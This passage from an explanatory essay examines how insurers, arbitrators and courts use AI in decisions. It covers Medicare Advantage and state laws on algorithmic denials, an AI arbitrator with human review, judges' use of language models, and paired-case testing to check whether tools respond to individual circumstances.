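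The agency applied the rule to AI in a memo of 6 February 2024. According to the AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, the memo allows insurers to use algorithms as aids but forbids them from basing decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own records. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes a passage that closely fits nH Predict. Software may predict how long a patient will need care, but the insurer can't end coverage based on that prediction and must assess the patient's condition before sending notice. Lokken's care ended before the rule could have helped him.

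Several states have passed laws of their own for private health insurance.

| Rule | What it requires | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, from 2024 | Decisions based on the patient's own history, doctor's advice and notes | Federal audits; appeals by patients |
| California SB 1120, from January 2025 | Software must use the patient's own clinical circumstances and not group data alone; only a qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary | State regulators can inspect the software |
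| Texas SB 815, from September 2025 | No automated system may make a denial, even in part | The insurance commissioner can audit its use at any time |
| Maryland HB 820, from October 2025 | Much the same as California | State regulators can inspect the software |
| Nebraska LB 77, from January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary | Insurers must disclose that they use AI |
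| Arizona HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial for medical necessity and use independent judgment | Records of who reviewed it |

Medicare, California and Maryland regulate what a decision is based on, while Texas, Nebraska and Arizona mainly regulate who or what makes it. Rules about who decides are easier to check but offer patients less protection, because a doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show that the doctor read the file. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If they did, every denial could still have had a doctor's name on it.

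Rules about what a decision is based on address the fear more directly, but their wording is easy to satisfy. A tool that predicts length of stay from a patient's age, diagnosis and mobility uses facts about that patient, so its owner can say it does not rely on group data alone. But as Schauer argued, any prediction about an individual generalises from other people. Whether a tool uses personal facts matters less than whether its answer changes by the right amount when an important fact changes. None of these laws expressly requires insurers to test that.

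Insurers can also comply with these rules in writing but not in practice. The Health Plan, an insurer, has a written policy that forbids denying care solely because of generalised inferences about members with similar diagnoses, but a patient who is denied care cannot tell whether anyone followed it. In *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler (2026) argues that AI has made Medicare Advantage decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government must demand more information from insurers.

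Regulators who can inspect the software are in the best position to check, because they could run paired-case tests on it. State regulators probably can't do this for Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state rules about them. That override also limits patients' lawsuits. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory concludes from the UnitedHealth case that state claims can survive if they don't overlap with Medicare's standards. A claim that an insurer ignored a patient's circumstances comes very close to overlapping with them, which helps explain why the families are left arguing about a promise in a policy document.

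### An arbitrator that checks its understanding

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch, the system took only two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents alone, and only if both parties agreed to use it. The documents-only requirement excluded cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

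The system first summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary before the system analyses the dispute. It then drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

Letting the parties correct the summary is a better safeguard than most of the rules in the table, because the people most likely to notice a missing fact can add it before the omission affects the result. But a builder who sees that the summary mentions a flooded site still can't tell whether the flood affected the award. That depends on the human arbitrator, who might defer to a well-written draft.

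No published figures appear to exist on how often parties correct the summaries or how often arbitrators change the result. If arbitrators almost never changed a draft, the drafts might be excellent or the review might be a formality. Planting errors in a few drafts and checking whether arbitrators catch them would show which.

### How judges use language models

A review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, described in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), found that courts were already using AI for administrative and judicial tasks, mostly without attracting attention. In a 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges, reported in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), more than 60 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. About 20 per cent formally banned AI in their chambers, 18 per cent discouraged it, and nearly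 a quarter had no official policy.

These figures cover any use of AI at work, so they do not show that AI is deciding cases. Judges more often used AI built into legal research services than general models such as Claude or ChatGPT. The percentages are approximate because the survey had only 112 respondents, and judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

Careless use of AI can still misrepresent a person's case. Two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders that contained invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them. The mistakes were found because the parties could compare the orders with the record. It would be harder to notice that a draft had left out a fact.

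Ho and Martin's demonstrations show how this might happen. They asked Claude Fable 5 to examine objections to the repeal of some US environmental regulations, which had attracted 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes it produced a useful memorandum with checkable citations, but it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search, so a judge who read only the memorandum would not know which objections it had missed. When they had a model write questions for a court hearing, it gave each issue a share of the questions in proportion to its space in the lawyers' briefs. But judges often use hearings to ask about what the lawyers avoided, and those questions are the most likely to bring out a missing circumstance.

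South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data. Such a model could make sentences more consistent, but it could also learn the courts' prejudices, as models tested on Chinese cases apparently did.

### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Most official guidance, like Quebec's, is meant to keep the decision with a judge. In the United States, interim guidance that the federal courts adopted in July 2025 but did not publish warns against delegating core judicial functions. California lets individual courts ban generative AI from chambers.

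In India, Kerala's High Court told its district courts in July 2025 not to use AI to reach findings or judgments. Anjaria's remarks on individual cases came in a September 2026 speech, not a ruling. At the same event, IANS reports, the chief justice of Gujarat's High Court, Sunita Agarwal, called for clear rules separating the tasks AI may do from those that must remain "within the exclusive domain of human judgement".

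Such rules are hard to enforce, because a judge who adopts an AI draft word for word can produce the same document as one who wrote it. Litigants may have little recourse even if they suspect this. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* describes *Phillips v. Parlade*, a 2026 case in which a man alleged that a Nevada state judge had handed a ruling entirely to AI. A federal court held that judges are immune from such lawsuits because issuing a ruling is a judicial act. It did not decide whether the judge had used AI or whether doing so would have been lawful. An appeal can still correct a wrong result, but appellate courts usually review the ruling rather than how the judge produced it.

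### What past decisions cannot reveal

The records of a system in use show the decision each person received, not the one they would have received if one fact had been different. Investigators can compare similar patients, but two people with the same diagnosis and predicted stay may differ in ways nobody recorded. If the one with a note from a worried doctor got more days, the note might have been the reason, or the patient might have been visibly weaker.

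Changes in denials over time are just as ambiguous. UnitedHealth's denials could have doubled because the tool ignored patients' circumstances, because the company adopted stricter standards, or because it had previously paid for care that people did not need. A fall in denials would not show that the system had become more attentive either, since a system could approve everyone without considering their circumstances.

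Paired cases could separate these explanations without the source code that the court let UnitedHealth withhold. An independent expert would need only to run the same version of nH Predict on a file with and without, for instance, a note that the patient had fallen twice that week. This would show how the tool responds but not what the staff did with its prediction. To test the whole process, the expert would also need to send pairs of invented files through the ordinary queue to reviewers who did not know which files were real.
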